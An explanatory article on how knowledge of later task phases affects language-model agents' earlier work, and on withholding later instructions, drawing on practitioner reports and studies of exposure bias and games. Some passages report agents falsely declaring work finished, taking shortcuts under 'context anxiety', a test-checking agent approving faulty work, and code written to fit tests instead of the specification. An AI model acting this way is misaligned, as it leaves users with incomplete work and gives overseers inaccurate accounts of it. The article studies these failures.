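# How knowledge of later phases changes a language model's earlier work, and how designers withhold it

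## What a language model sees of a task's later phases

Language models such as Claude and ChatGPT now carry out long tasks that fall into phases, such as asking a client questions, writing a specification, and writing code. Each phase has its own purpose and product. While a model works on one phase, it can often read about later ones, usually because whoever set the task described all of it at the start. Some practitioners think this does harm. In *Building Great Agent Skills*, a talk on writing instructions for coding systems, Pocock (2026) described models that rush an important middle phase because the final objective is already visible to them. His remedy for such cases was withholding, which means keeping later instructions, goals and materials from the model until it needs them.

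Whether that is good advice depends partly on what text the model has at a given moment and how that text affects what it writes.

### Tokens, context and attention

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text to predict the next word from the words before it, then train it further to follow instructions. The trained model still writes by predicting. It computes how likely each possible next token is, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again.

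The context is all the text a model can read when it produces its next piece of output. Anthropic compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the training text, which the model can no longer look up. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, current Claude models accept a million tokens. At 3.5 characters a token, that is about the length of *War and Peace*. A description of every phase of a job fits easily, so designers seldom have to leave out the later phases for lack of room.

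Attention lets each new token draw on the text before it. *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) writes the operation as a weighted sum, α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ, where n is the number of positions in the context, each v is a list of numbers representing the text at one position, and each α is the weight that position receives. A phrase that occurs eight times therefore has eight chances to contribute. A model computes many such sums for every token, and none of them has a separate place for text that applies later. Training can teach a model to give an instruction little weight until it applies, and models do follow ordered instructions much of the time, but this behavior is learned, and the instruction can still affect the model's work before then.

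When people write that a model "sees" or "knows" something, they may mean only that it is in the model's context, or that training on it has affected the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model computes.

### Agents and what fills their context

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop with some independence. A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format, for instance to open a file or run a program. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An agent therefore gathers context as it works, and some of it may concern later phases of the task.

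A model's context already holds a good deal of text before the user types anything, including the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. In Claude Code, the starting context also includes a file of project instructions, notes from earlier sessions, the names of available tools and short descriptions of skills. A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup and reads the full instructions only when the skill looks relevant. This practice, called progressive disclosure, is usually meant to save context. It hides later phases only in part, since a model that is still asking its first question may already have the description of a skill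 for writing tests in its context.

Claude Code used to show the model more of a task's later phases. Its system prompt contained detailed instructions for reviewing and verifying code, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). These were included in every session, even when there was no code yet to review. Anthropic has since moved them into separate skills.

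A subagent is a separate model run, with its own context, that an agent starts to do one part of a task. It may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. A context boundary is the point where work passes to a fresh context, such as a subagent's, that holds only what someone deliberately handed over. The hand-off is the document or data that crosses this boundary.

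### A task in four phases

Suppose a user gives a coding agent the following prompt:

> Build a tool for booking the meeting rooms in our office. First ask me whatever you need to know. Then write a specification from my answers. Then write tests for the specification. Then write code that passes the tests.

The phases of this task have to happen in order, because the specification depends on the user's answers, the tests depend on the specification, and the code comes last. The instructions for every phase are in the text from the start, so the model has already read the one about code when it begins its first question. It cannot see the user's answers or the finished specification, because nobody has written them yet, but it can see every instruction for dealing with them.

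A model's probability of producing a given output is the product of its probabilities of producing each token in turn, and each of those depends on the whole input plus the tokens written so far. The questions therefore come from p(questions | instructions 1, 2, 3 and 4), not p(questions | instruction 1), and every token of every question is conditioned on the instruction about code. That instruction may still have little or no effect on the questions.

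A model that sees the instructions for every phase has to work out which ones apply now. Yang and colleagues observe that a procedure can be relevant to a task while containing actions that do not apply to the task's current state. "Write code that passes the tests" is relevant to the booking tool from the start but does not apply until there are tests. Adding a line that tells the model to disregard phase four for now would leave the instruction in the prompt and mention phase four again. This is presumably why Pocock, in *writing-for-agents skill*, holds that hiding later steps works only across a real context boundary.

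Four things could go wrong with the booking tool:

- The model asks two or three questions and stops, because the specification comes next.
- It starts writing code while it should still be asking.
- It settles on a design early and bends the specification to that design, whatever the user answers.
- It writes code that fits the tests and does not do what the specification requires.

The last of these concerns a later phase even though the tests come before the code in this task, because someone runs them afterward to judge the result. A model that can read the test file while writing the code can see how its work will be judged.

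### What a model may know of the future, and how

Knowledge of what follows can include more than later instructions. A model may know the final goal, meaning what the whole job is for. It may also have access to a later-phase artefact, which belongs to a later phase but is visible earlier, such as a test file, a report template, a marking rubric or the expected answer. A model can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. If a user tells the model that the office wants a booking tool but mentions only the questions, the model has the goal and no later instructions. Or the project folder might hold a test file from an earlier attempt, though the prompt never mentions it.

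Artefacts of this kind are common in agents' contexts, and people often put them there on purpose. Anthropic recommends giving its 2026 models rich reference material, such as a detailed test suite that serves as the specification, or rubrics that separate checking agents can apply.

A model can be told about later phases in its context, or it can infer them from clues. Anthropic gives the example of a file called test_utils.py, whose purpose an agent will interpret differently, without opening it, depending on whether it sits in a folder of tests or among the program's core logic. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which a model being tested receives part of the evidence on a patient and must choose whether to give a diagnosis, ask for more evidence or leave the decision to someone else. As a precaution, the designers showed the model a list of possible questions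 only if it chose to ask. Although the list contains no answers, a model that saw it from the start would have known that evidence was still missing, which is a large part of what it was supposed to judge for itself.

A model can also know about later phases from its training. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that people build around models, describes how training stores general knowledge and habits of reasoning in the weights, where they are hard to update selectively. A model that has read many software projects knows without being told that code tends to come after a specification.

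In the booking example, the kinds of knowledge and the routes combine like this:

| | Written into the context | Inferred from clues | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later instructions | The prompt asks for tests, then code | The agent's list of skills includes one for writing tests | Specifications usually lead to tests and code |
| Final goal | The prompt asks for a room-booking tool | The project folder has the name "room-booking" | Questions about rooms and opening hours usually come before a booking system |
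| Later-phase artefact | The user pastes in the test file | A test file's name reveals which features it covers | The tests are public, and the model saw them in training |

A designer has most control over the first column. Deleting the last sentence of the prompt removes the instruction about code from the context but doesn't change the other two columns.

### The claim, and a test of it

Designers withhold content about later phases because they worry that adding it would make the model's output in the current phase worse, even with that phase's instructions unchanged.

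The claim that knowing about later phases makes a model's earlier work worse is about the difference between two sets of runs. Both sets use the same model, user, tools and instructions for asking the user questions. In one set, the model reads only about the questions, and in the other it also reads about the specification, the tests and the code. Identical inputs can produce different outputs, so a change has to show up across many runs, not just a single pair. The work is worse if it does the phase's own job less well. For example, questions that miss something the user could have supplied are worse even if the code happens to run. The added content also complicates the comparison by making the prompt longer, because models recall material less accurately as their context grows.

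Practitioners' reports seldom include such a comparison. Pocock's example is plan mode, in which a coding agent is meant to plan before it builds. The agent asks a few clarifying questions and then quickly produces a plan. Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026), in *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents*, found a similar problem at the communications company Infobip, where planning modes pushed agents to finalize plans before the problem was well enough understood. Neither report measures the effect of hiding the plan while keeping everything else the same, and Kapetanovic and colleagues write that the field has no established way to tell whether a phased workflow improves results.

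In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) ran a controlled comparison in finance. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls and asked it to score the sentiment about the business from −1 to 1. A second version of the prompt was identical except for one added sentence, which disclosed that the score would later go into a regression to predict the company's monthly stock returns. Both versions used the same transcripts and model.

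For months before October 2023, when the model's training data ended, scores from the prompt with the extra sentence disclosing the goal predicted returns better than scores from the other prompts. The advantage disappeared for later months. Cao and colleagues conclude that the stated goal led the model to rely on patterns linked to returns that it had learned in training. The effect therefore combined two of the routes, a goal written into the context and knowledge already in the weights. They add that a model may also infer an unstated goal from earlier prompts or from the way a task is framed.

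That is good evidence for the first half of the claim, since one short sentence about a later phase changed the output of the phase before it. The second half takes more interpretation because there is no true sentiment score to check against. Before the cutoff, the altered scores worked better for the later task mentioned in the extra sentence. They look worse only as a measure of what the company said on the call, which is what the instruction asked for. The reason to think they are worse in this sense is that their advantage disappeared once the model could no longer have learned how the shares had done. The study also used a small, old model and single prompts with no agent, so how far the result applies to a coding agent interviewing a user is a guess.

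### When knowing the future helps

The sentence that Cao and colleagues added is close to what Anthropic has told its customers to add. In a 2025 guide to clear prompting, Anthropic advised them to tell the model how its results will be used, what the end goal is, what workflow the task belongs to and where the task fits in that workflow. Anthropic gives similar advice for newer models in *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, which recommends giving the reason along with the request, saying that the model tends to do better when it understands the intent. Neither guide provides figures to support this advice, which rests on a vendor's experience with its own product. That evidence is about as strong as Pocock's observation, which supports the opposite conclusion.

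Some designers show a model the later phases of a task to keep its work within the current one. *AgentX* (2025) splits a job into stages and gives the component that plans each stage a list of the completed, current and remaining stages. The list is meant to keep the planner from planning work that belongs to another stage. Other designers hide later phases to prevent the same mistake.

The two kinds of advice conflict less than they seem to, because phases have different purposes. A sentiment score is supposed to be independent of its use, so any knowledge of that use contaminates it. But a model choosing questions for a client would have little to go on if it didn't know the office wanted a booking tool, and would probably waste the client's time. It is much less clear that the model needs to know, while asking, that it will write the code itself three phases later.

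## Ending a step too early because the next one is in view

If the model building the booking tool stops after two or three questions, it may leave out things the user could easily have told it. Pocock calls this premature completion, which means ending a step before its work is done. In his writing-for-agents skill, a guide to writing instructions for agents, he explains that seeing later steps pulls the model towards finishing the current one, while the completion criterion, the condition for counting a step as done, resists that pull.

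A completion criterion helps prevent an agent from ending a step too early if the agent can tell from it whether the step is done. Pocock also wants the criterion to require enough work. An agent can meet "produce a change list" with three lines, so he prefers a criterion that requires the agent to account for every item that changed.

Pocock's main example is plan mode, in which the model asks few questions and hurries the plan. He recommends it in *An Introduction To Plan Mode* as a way to discuss requirements and check assumptions, but in his 2026 talk he preferred to split the work between two skills. With grill-with-docs, the model only asks questions. With 2PRD, it turns the answers into a product requirements document. The model doesn't see the 2PRD instructions while it is asking questions.

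In his guide, Pocock advises authors to sharpen the completion criterion before trying this split, since that is a small, easy edit. They should hide the later steps only if the criterion is bound to stay fuzzy and they have seen the agent rush. Even then, hiding works only across a real context boundary. Every split also adds either another skill for the user to remember or another description to the model's context.

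### The argument, premise by premise

All of this rests on one practitioner's observations. According to AI Hero's *The /writing-for-agents Skill*, a page on Pocock's own site, the guide has no automated evaluation. Authors check a document by running it and looking for the failures that the guide names. Applied to plan mode, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent stops asking questions before that work is done.
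2. The instruction to write a plan is in its context while it asks.
3. That instruction makes it more likely to stop.
4. A clearer completion criterion makes it less likely to stop.
5. Taking the plan out of its context leads to better questioning.

It is plausible that agents stop asking too soon, and Kapetanovic and colleagues saw much the same at Infobip. But a short interview is sometimes sufficient, and three questions may be plenty for an office with one meeting room and six staff. An interview ends too soon if the agent leaves open something the user could have settled, and Pocock doesn't count such gaps. It is easier to establish whether the plan is in the context, since anyone can read the prompt, and in plan mode it is there by design.

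Pocock writes of attention slipping towards being done. He means attention in the everyday sense and hasn't measured any weights inside a model, but his idea can be expressed in terms of probability. If a model conducting an interview has the same probability h of moving on after each answer, it asks 1/h questions on average. That is ten questions at h = 0.1 and four at h = 0.25, so a visible plan would need only a modest influence at each turn to cut the interview by more than half. These values of h are invented, and Pocock gives no real ones for runs with and without the plan in view.

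Agents also stop early when there is no later step. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, by ericfode, summarizes a problem Anthropic found when it spread a coding project over many sessions: agents in later sessions saw the progress so far and wrongly declared the whole project finished, even though no step came after it. Early stopping can have several causes, so this doesn't refute Pocock, but it makes a rush in plan mode weak evidence that knowing about the next step caused it.

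Some indirect evidence supports clear criteria. Anthropic built a system in which one agent wrote software and another tested it. Before each stretch of work, the two agreed on what "done" would mean. One stretch, on a single part of a program for making video games, had 27 criteria. The user could play a game in the finished program, whereas a single agent given the same one-sentence prompt produced a program in which the game didn't respond to the controls. However, the larger system also had a planning agent and repeated rounds of feedback, and it cost more than 20 times as much, so it's unclear how much the criteria contributed. The testing agent also has to hold the work to the criteria. In early runs it found real faults, decided they were minor, and approved the work.

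Pocock's replacement for plan mode did more than hide the plan. His *9 Things People Get Wrong With /grill-me and /grill-with-docs* describes the questioning skill as asking relentless questions until agent and user reach a shared understanding. His guide recommends "relentless" as a stronger word to use when "be thorough" has no effect, so if the interviews became longer, that word may be the reason. "A shared understanding" is also very close to "understanding reached", the guide's example of a vague criterion.

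### Other explanations for the rush

A vague criterion for finishing a step might be enough to make a model end it too early, even if the next step is hidden. If the instructions don't distinguish a finished interview from an unfinished one, the model has little reason to ask a fifth question.

In *Agent Skills*, Osmani (2026) argues that coding agents take the shortest path to "done" because training rewards them for completing the task, not for producing the specification or tests that a careful engineer would also write. He recommends ending every step with concrete evidence, such as a passing test run or a reviewer's approval. He also lists common excuses for skipping a step and rebuts each one. This is also opinion based on experience, and he gives no data.

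The problem may also be specific to asking questions. gu-log's blog post *Matt Pocock* (2026) quotes Pocock as making the agent question him "far past its own instincts". The post argues that training pushes models to be useful quickly, so they ask two or three questions and then start producing output. If so, the same model might be thorough in a phase that involves only reading code. Pocock's plan-mode example can't settle this, because the phase the agent rushed was a questioning phase.

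These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about what each remedy would do on its own:

| Cause of the rush | Hide the plan, keep the vague criterion | Keep the plan visible, sharpen the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Pull from visible later steps | More questions | More questions, if the criterion resists the pull |
| Vague criterion | No change | More questions |
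| Training that rewards finishing | Little change | More questions, if the agent can't claim to be done without evidence |
| Habit of avoiding questions | Little change | More questions, if the criterion requires the user's answers |

Sharpening the criterion has a fair chance of working in every row, while hiding the plan helps much only if Pocock is right about the pull of later steps. That is a better reason to sharpen the criterion first, as he recommends, than how little effort it takes. But because a sharper criterion can work whatever the cause, an author who stops the rushing this way has learned almost nothing about why the model rushed.

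### A vague criterion and a sharp one

Suppose the booking prompt ends its questioning phase like this:

> Ask me questions until you have reached an understanding of what I need.

The model asks which rooms people can book and who can book them. The user answers both questions. The model could now write that it understands what the user needs, and nothing in its context would contradict it. Compare this version:

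> List every open decision about the tool and ask me about each one. You are done when every line has my answer next to it.

After the same two answers, the list might look like this:

| Open decision | User's answer |
|---|---|
| Which rooms can people book? | The four on the second floor |
| Who can book them? | All staff |
| How long can a booking last? | |
| What happens if two people want the same time? | |
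| Can someone book a weekly meeting in one go? | |
| Who can cancel another person's booking? | |

Four blank lines are now in the context when the model decides whether to ask again or move on. To move on, it would have to ignore text it has just written. A simple program could also check for blanks and block the next phase if it finds any.

Even with the sharper version, a model that tends to finish early could list only two decisions, get answers to both and honestly meet the criterion. To prevent this, the user would have to check the list or require headings such as people, times and cancellations. The word "my" also matters, because without it the model could fill in the blanks with its own guesses.

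A good criterion for the questions may reveal some of what designers meant to hide, because the model can't tell which decisions are open without a rough idea of what the specification will contain.

### Wrapping up when the context seems nearly full

A model may also have information about how much context it has left. In September 2025 the company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin around Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model began to summarize its progress and settle on fixes more quickly as it approached its context limit, which Cognition called "context anxiety". The model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even when it had plenty of room, and it consistently underestimated how many tokens remained.

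Cognition's engineers first put a reminder at the start of the prompt. When that wasn't enough, they added another at the end. They got better results by switching on a version of the model that accepts a million tokens but capping actual use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts.

That trick is close to an experiment. The cap kept the context from growing past 200,000 tokens, so a full context is unlikely to explain the earlier shortcuts. Cognition doesn't report how many runs it did or how often tasks went unfinished, but its evidence is still better than Pocock's, because the engineers left the task as it was and changed how far away the limit, and so the end of the work, appeared to be.

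Anthropic saw the same behavior in Sonnet 4.5 and dealt with it differently. Its usual method for long sessions was compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary and the same agent carries on. Anthropic found that the model could still wrap up early after compaction, so it switched to resets, which clear the context and start a fresh agent with a structured hand-off. This worked, but it made the software more complicated, used more tokens and made waits longer.

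*Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when Anthropic ran the same software with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer wrapped up early, and the resets had become "dead weight". So a designer who hides later phases because one model rushed should check whether the next one does too. Pocock's condition that authors must observe the rush before they hide anything is sensible for the same reason.

### Games with a known last round

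Researchers have tested knowledge of the end under much tighter control in games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Players who meet repeatedly have a reason to cooperate, since it may keep the other player cooperating later. That reason disappears in the last round, so players who know it is the last should both defect. This means cooperating in the second-to-last round can't influence the last one, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it works only if the players know which round is last.

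The cleanest comparison is in Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which used a similar game with two agents. In each period an agent could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The software stopped every game after at most ten periods. The prompt described the number of periods as unknown in one version and as exactly ten in the other. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games per version.

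Telling the agents when the game would end changed how they played near the beginning. All 80 games ended in an attack when the agents knew the end, compared with 65% of 80 games when they didn't. With the end known, attacks came after an average of only 1.7 peaceful periods, well before the tenth, and the agents' private explanations included explicit backward-induction arguments.

This is less clearly related to rushing. Under the rules of the game, attacking was a reasonable response to a known end. Leaving out questions about the booking tool is just a mistake, unless training has in effect rewarded the model for finishing, as Osmani thinks.

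In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in a prisoner's dilemma with either a known or an uncertain end. Some prompts gave a fixed number of rounds, and others gave a probability δ that the game would continue after each round, for an expected length of 1/(1 − δ) rounds. With δ at 0, 0.5 and 0.75, the expected lengths match fixed games of one, two and four rounds.

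The payoffs show when cooperation is worthwhile. Two cooperators earn 65 each per round, two defectors earn 35 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 100. If both players cooperate throughout, each earns 65/(1 − δ) on average. A player who defects at once, against a partner who then defects for good, earns 100 + 35δ/(1 − δ) on average. Cooperation does at least as well when δ is at least 35/65, or about 0.54. A player following this reasoning would have no incentive to keep cooperating at δ = 0.5, but would at δ = 0.75.

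The percentages of cooperative choices, with those from an earlier study of people for comparison, were:

| Expected rounds | People, fixed end | People, uncertain end | Models, fixed end | Models, uncertain end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 16.2 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 27.4 | 21.4 | 38.4 |
| 4 | 21.4 | 37.6 | 24.0 | 37.8 |

People cooperated more as the chance of continuing rose from 0.5 to 0.75, but the models didn't. A game with no chance of continuing (top row) is a one-round game, and people treated it as one. But the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned continuation, even though it put the chance at zero. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models were responding to the forward-looking wording.

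The change came from Anthropic's two models. Claude 3.5 went from 37.5% cooperation to 100%, and Claude 3.7 from 25% to 62.5%, while the other four models averaged about 9% under both wordings. For Anthropic's two, text about a future that could not happen changed the present move. This suggests that mentioning later phases in a prompt can have an effect even when it tells the model nothing useful. These are old models, though, and the study had only six.

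Newer models differ widely in how they treat a last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models that they would play ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, more than half of ninth rounds, and no tenth rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in close to 100% of first rounds and 57% of tenth rounds. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20% of last rounds. Part of Claude's decline may be a response to its opponents rather than to the approaching end, because the strongest models played against fixed strategies, some of which defect, and Claude rarely cooperated after a defection.

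Affonso had no version that hid the number of rounds. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested only that case. Its prompts showed the current round number but not the total of 15, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The two studies used different setups, so their figures can't safely be compared directly. Still, a sudden drop to zero in round ten, like Gemini's, is hard to explain unless the model was using the announced number of rounds.

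Relatively small models may respond to an announced end without changing their play in the last round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in a game where four players decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot each round. The pot pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in it, so a player always earns more by keeping tokens. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an indefinite end than when it had a fixed one. At all but one of the randomness settings, it still contributed its usual amount in the final round, even when the prompt pointed out that this was the last round. The smaller models in the study played the same way whether the end was fixed or not. Teo thinks that working backward from the last round may take a more capable model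 than any in the study.

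## Taking actions that belong to a later step

The model building the booking tool might start writing code while it should still be asking questions. A tool call is text like any other output, so the context can make a file-creation call more likely even before the specification exists.

Agents sometimes act too early. *SkillDAG* (2026) sorts 46 failures from 140 runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands such as "open microwave 1". In 32 of them, the agent kept repeating commands that had no effect, most often because it tried to use an object in another room before going there. In five others, it put an object in its final place without first changing it as the task required, such as by heating it. Agents in the JourneyBench benchmark also move on after a step has failed. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) describes agents that have a sensible skill but apply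 it mechanically or overlook a condition for using it.

It's hard to tell what caused such failures. The agent may have lost track of which step it was on, in which case the wording of its instructions had little to do with the failure. Testing whether the wording matters requires changing it while keeping everything else the same.

### The microwave test

Yang and colleagues ran such a test on 165 moments from the middle of successful ALFWorld runs. For each moment they chose a distractor, an action that fits the overall task but that the environment would not accept yet. Suppose the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the table, but hasn't found the egg. The right next action might be "go to fridge 1". The distractor might be "open microwave 1", which the agent can't do from across the kitchen.

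They then varied how often the distractor's keyword, here "microwave", appeared in the five skills supplied to the model. They first replaced every occurrence with a neutral word, then filled a fixed set of slots with short phrases, some containing the keyword, so that it appeared 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. The word count stayed the same, and the keyword did not appear in the task description or the correct action.

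The model did not write freely in this test. Yang and colleagues calculated its support for each action on a fixed list, which held up to 16 allowed actions and the distractor. The score for an action with n tokens is its average log-probability per token:

S = [log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(aₙ)] / n

Dividing by n keeps a long action from scoring badly just because it is long. An action with two tokens of probability 0.5 and 0.2 scores −1.15, the same as one whose tokens each have a probability of about 0.32. The scores were then converted into shares that add up to 1 across the list. A distractor's share therefore measures its support relative to the other actions on the list, and an agent writing freely could be much less likely to choose it.

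With Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the distractor's share rose as its keyword became more frequent, even though the action was still impossible. Yang and colleagues call this procedural exposure bias.

Two controls suggest that the keyword itself raised the distractor's share. When the keyword appeared eight times, replacing it with a neutral word reduced that share substantially, while replacing an unrelated word that occurred equally often made little difference. Only 128 of the 165 moments had a suitable unrelated word, so the two controls don't cover quite the same cases.

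### How repeated words add up

To set the weights in an attention sum, the model first computes a score s for each position, then converts the scores:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)]

Here αⱼ is the weight of position j, N is the number of positions, and exp(s) is about 2.718 raised to the power s. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose 1,000 positions each have a score of 0, and each occurrence of a keyword has a score of 3. Each of the 1,000 positions contributes exp(0) = 1 to the total, and each keyword occurrence contributes exp(3), or about 20.1. If the keyword occurs once, it gets 20.1/1,020.1, or about 2% of the attention. If it occurs eight times, the eight occurrences together get 160.7/1,160.7, or about 14%, although each one's share falls to about 1.7%. Yang and colleagues also say of their experiment that repetition can have an effect without any one occurrence gaining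 weight.

The keyword's score matters as much as the number of mentions. If its score were 0, like everything else's, eight mentions would get only 0.8%. Training that lowers the scores of later steps could therefore offset the effect of many mentions.

The scores in this example are invented. The information a real model draws from a position can also make an action less likely. In Qwen3.5-9B, support for the distractor barely showed in the early layers and grew toward the output.

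Yang and colleagues also copied the outputs of the feed-forward parts, which process each position separately, from runs with eight mentions into runs with none. This partly reproduced the rise in the distractor's score in Google's Gemma-4-31B, but lowered the score in Qwen3.5-9B. So the two models show the same bias but handle it differently internally.

### The size of the effect

For each moment, Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the distractor's total log-probability against the number of mentions. They did this for skills supplied as ordinary text, as a picture of the same text, and as a picture of a formatted card. The average slopes are below, with the factor by which each extra mention would multiply the distractor's probability.

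| Form of the skills | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.741 (× 2.1) | 2.657 (× 14) |
| Picture of plain text | 0.467 (× 1.6) | 1.283 (× 3.6) |
| Picture of a formatted card | 0.552 (× 1.7) | 1.361 (× 3.9) |

A factor of 14 sounds alarming, but it multiplies the probability of an action that may have been extremely unlikely to begin with.

Plain pictures reduced the slope by 37% in Qwen3.5-9B and 52% in Gemma. The reduction doesn't seem to come from trouble reading the pictures, because when the prompt asked for the most frequent object in the skills, repeating the keyword made it a more probable answer in both formats. Part of the bias therefore seems to depend on the keyword appearing as repeated text tokens, though about half or more of it remained with pictures.

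A separate test gives a better idea of what an agent would do. It used 185 moments from 64 successful runs, and this time the environment would have accepted the competing action. The model wrote its next action freely, always taking the most likely token. With text, each extra mention raised how often the model chose the competing action by 0.91 percentage points, or about 7 points over eight mentions (roughly 13 of the 185 moments). With pictures, the increase over eight mentions was about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the formats runs from 0.11 to 1.20 points per mention, so pictures probably help, but how much is uncertain.

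Seven points is a modest effect for eight mentions, and taking the wrong action often did little harm. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B take either the correct or the competing action from the same point, then continue on its own. With text skills, when both attempts succeeded, the one that began with the competing action took 2.3 more steps on average. At four mentions, the success rate was 30% after the competing action and 41% after the correct one. The gaps in success rate at zero and eight mentions were smaller and could be due to chance.

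An agent can open a microwave too early and still finish the task. Writing code too early may do more damage, because the file stays in the project and the agent may reread it when it writes the specification.

### Repeated is not the same as later

Yang and colleagues varied how often the prompts mentioned an action, but not whether the prompts labeled it as a later step. The distractor action had to be relevant to the task and impossible at that moment, but the successful run didn't have to include it afterward. In the test with freely written actions, the competing action was possible immediately.

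The results therefore can't show whether "then write code" draws a model toward code less than "write code" does. A direct test would keep the number of mentions constant and change only the words that indicate when the step applies.

The comparison between no mentions and one is the closest match to withholding, but it removes only the keyword, and the model still has five skills to read. The result supports hiding later phases only indirectly, though it is evidence against the assumption that text about an action has no effect until the action becomes possible.

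A simpler remedy may be to mention the later step only once. The booking prompt uses the word "code" once, while Claude Code's old instructions for reviewing and verifying code must have used it far more often. Where a premature action would be harmful, a designer can also remove the tool it needs.

### The same text also helps

It would be a mistake to conclude that the skills did harm overall. Yang and colleagues ran complete tasks in ALFWorld, in ScienceWorld, where agents carry out elementary science procedures, and in WebShop, a simulated online store. Text skills raised the average success rate of all four models they tested:

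| Model | No skills | Skills as text | Skills as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.2% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.3% | 53.1% | 53.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 41.0% | 57.2% | 58.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7% | 56.3% | 58.6% |

Text skills raised Gemma's completion rate on ALFWorld tasks that involved heating something from 0% to 78%. The instructions that explain how to heat an egg may well be the same ones that lead a model to go to the microwave too soon.

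Text skills didn't always help. In WebShop, Qwen3.5-9B scored 13.5% with them and 14.0% without. On ScienceWorld's measurement tasks, three of the four models lost 15 points. Exposure bias might explain some of these losses, but these runs didn't vary the number of mentions, so there's no way to tell. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues don't claim that the weaker bias explains why pictures beat text.

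These figures compare having the skills with never having them. A designer who withholds each instruction until its step begins might keep most of the benefit while avoiding some of the bias. Yang and colleagues did not test supplying the skills this way.

### Words that merely appeared in the prompt

Procedural exposure bias resembles a more basic tendency that Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. A model gives a higher probability to words that have appeared in its prompt, whether or not they are relevant to the question. In the experiments, models completed factual statements, such as one about the color of a mango's flesh, after an unrelated sentence or a single random word. Putting "Promotion" before the question made "Promotion" a more likely answer.

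The probabilities of such words often rose by a factor of 10 to 100, but they started between 0.001% and 0.1%, so most of the words remained unlikely. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Related statements sometimes helped, because they made clear what kind of answer was expected. After "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favored "love" and "football", but it favored "Spanish" when the prompt also included a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia. An instruction about code could similarly help by showing the model what sort of questions to ask about the booking tool.

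Niu and colleagues traced much of the effect to a small share of the model's attention heads, the units that each compute one of the weighted sums. When they switched off 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads for questions about capital cities, the misleading city's average rank among possible next tokens fell from about 38th to 1,290th, close to its rank without the misleading sentence. The model's other abilities declined only slightly.

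Earlier work found different heads for different kinds of fact, but the newest test suggests considerable overlap. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) put a true sentence before a similar question, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". In 75.5% of 2,280 test prompts, the model favored the right answer without the extra sentence, and adding the sentence noticeably reduced that answer's lead. A search across many kinds of fact found a set of 80 heads that reduced the effect, and 75 of them also appeared in searches on single kinds. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

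An answer's lead over the alternatives can shrink without the answer changing. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, also let models answer freely. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79% to 45%. The version trained to follow instructions fell only from 79% to 73%, and a similarly trained version of Mistral-7B lost no accuracy. Agents run on models with this kind of training, so the smaller losses are the better guide to how agents would perform.

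### Do larger models grow out of it?

The evidence on model size is mixed. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a prompt raised a word's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. As models grew from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the boost from a related true statement fell from 7.06 to 3.90, while the boost to a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Instructions for a later phase are more like the related statements, which is encouraging, but the models tested are old and had no instruction training.

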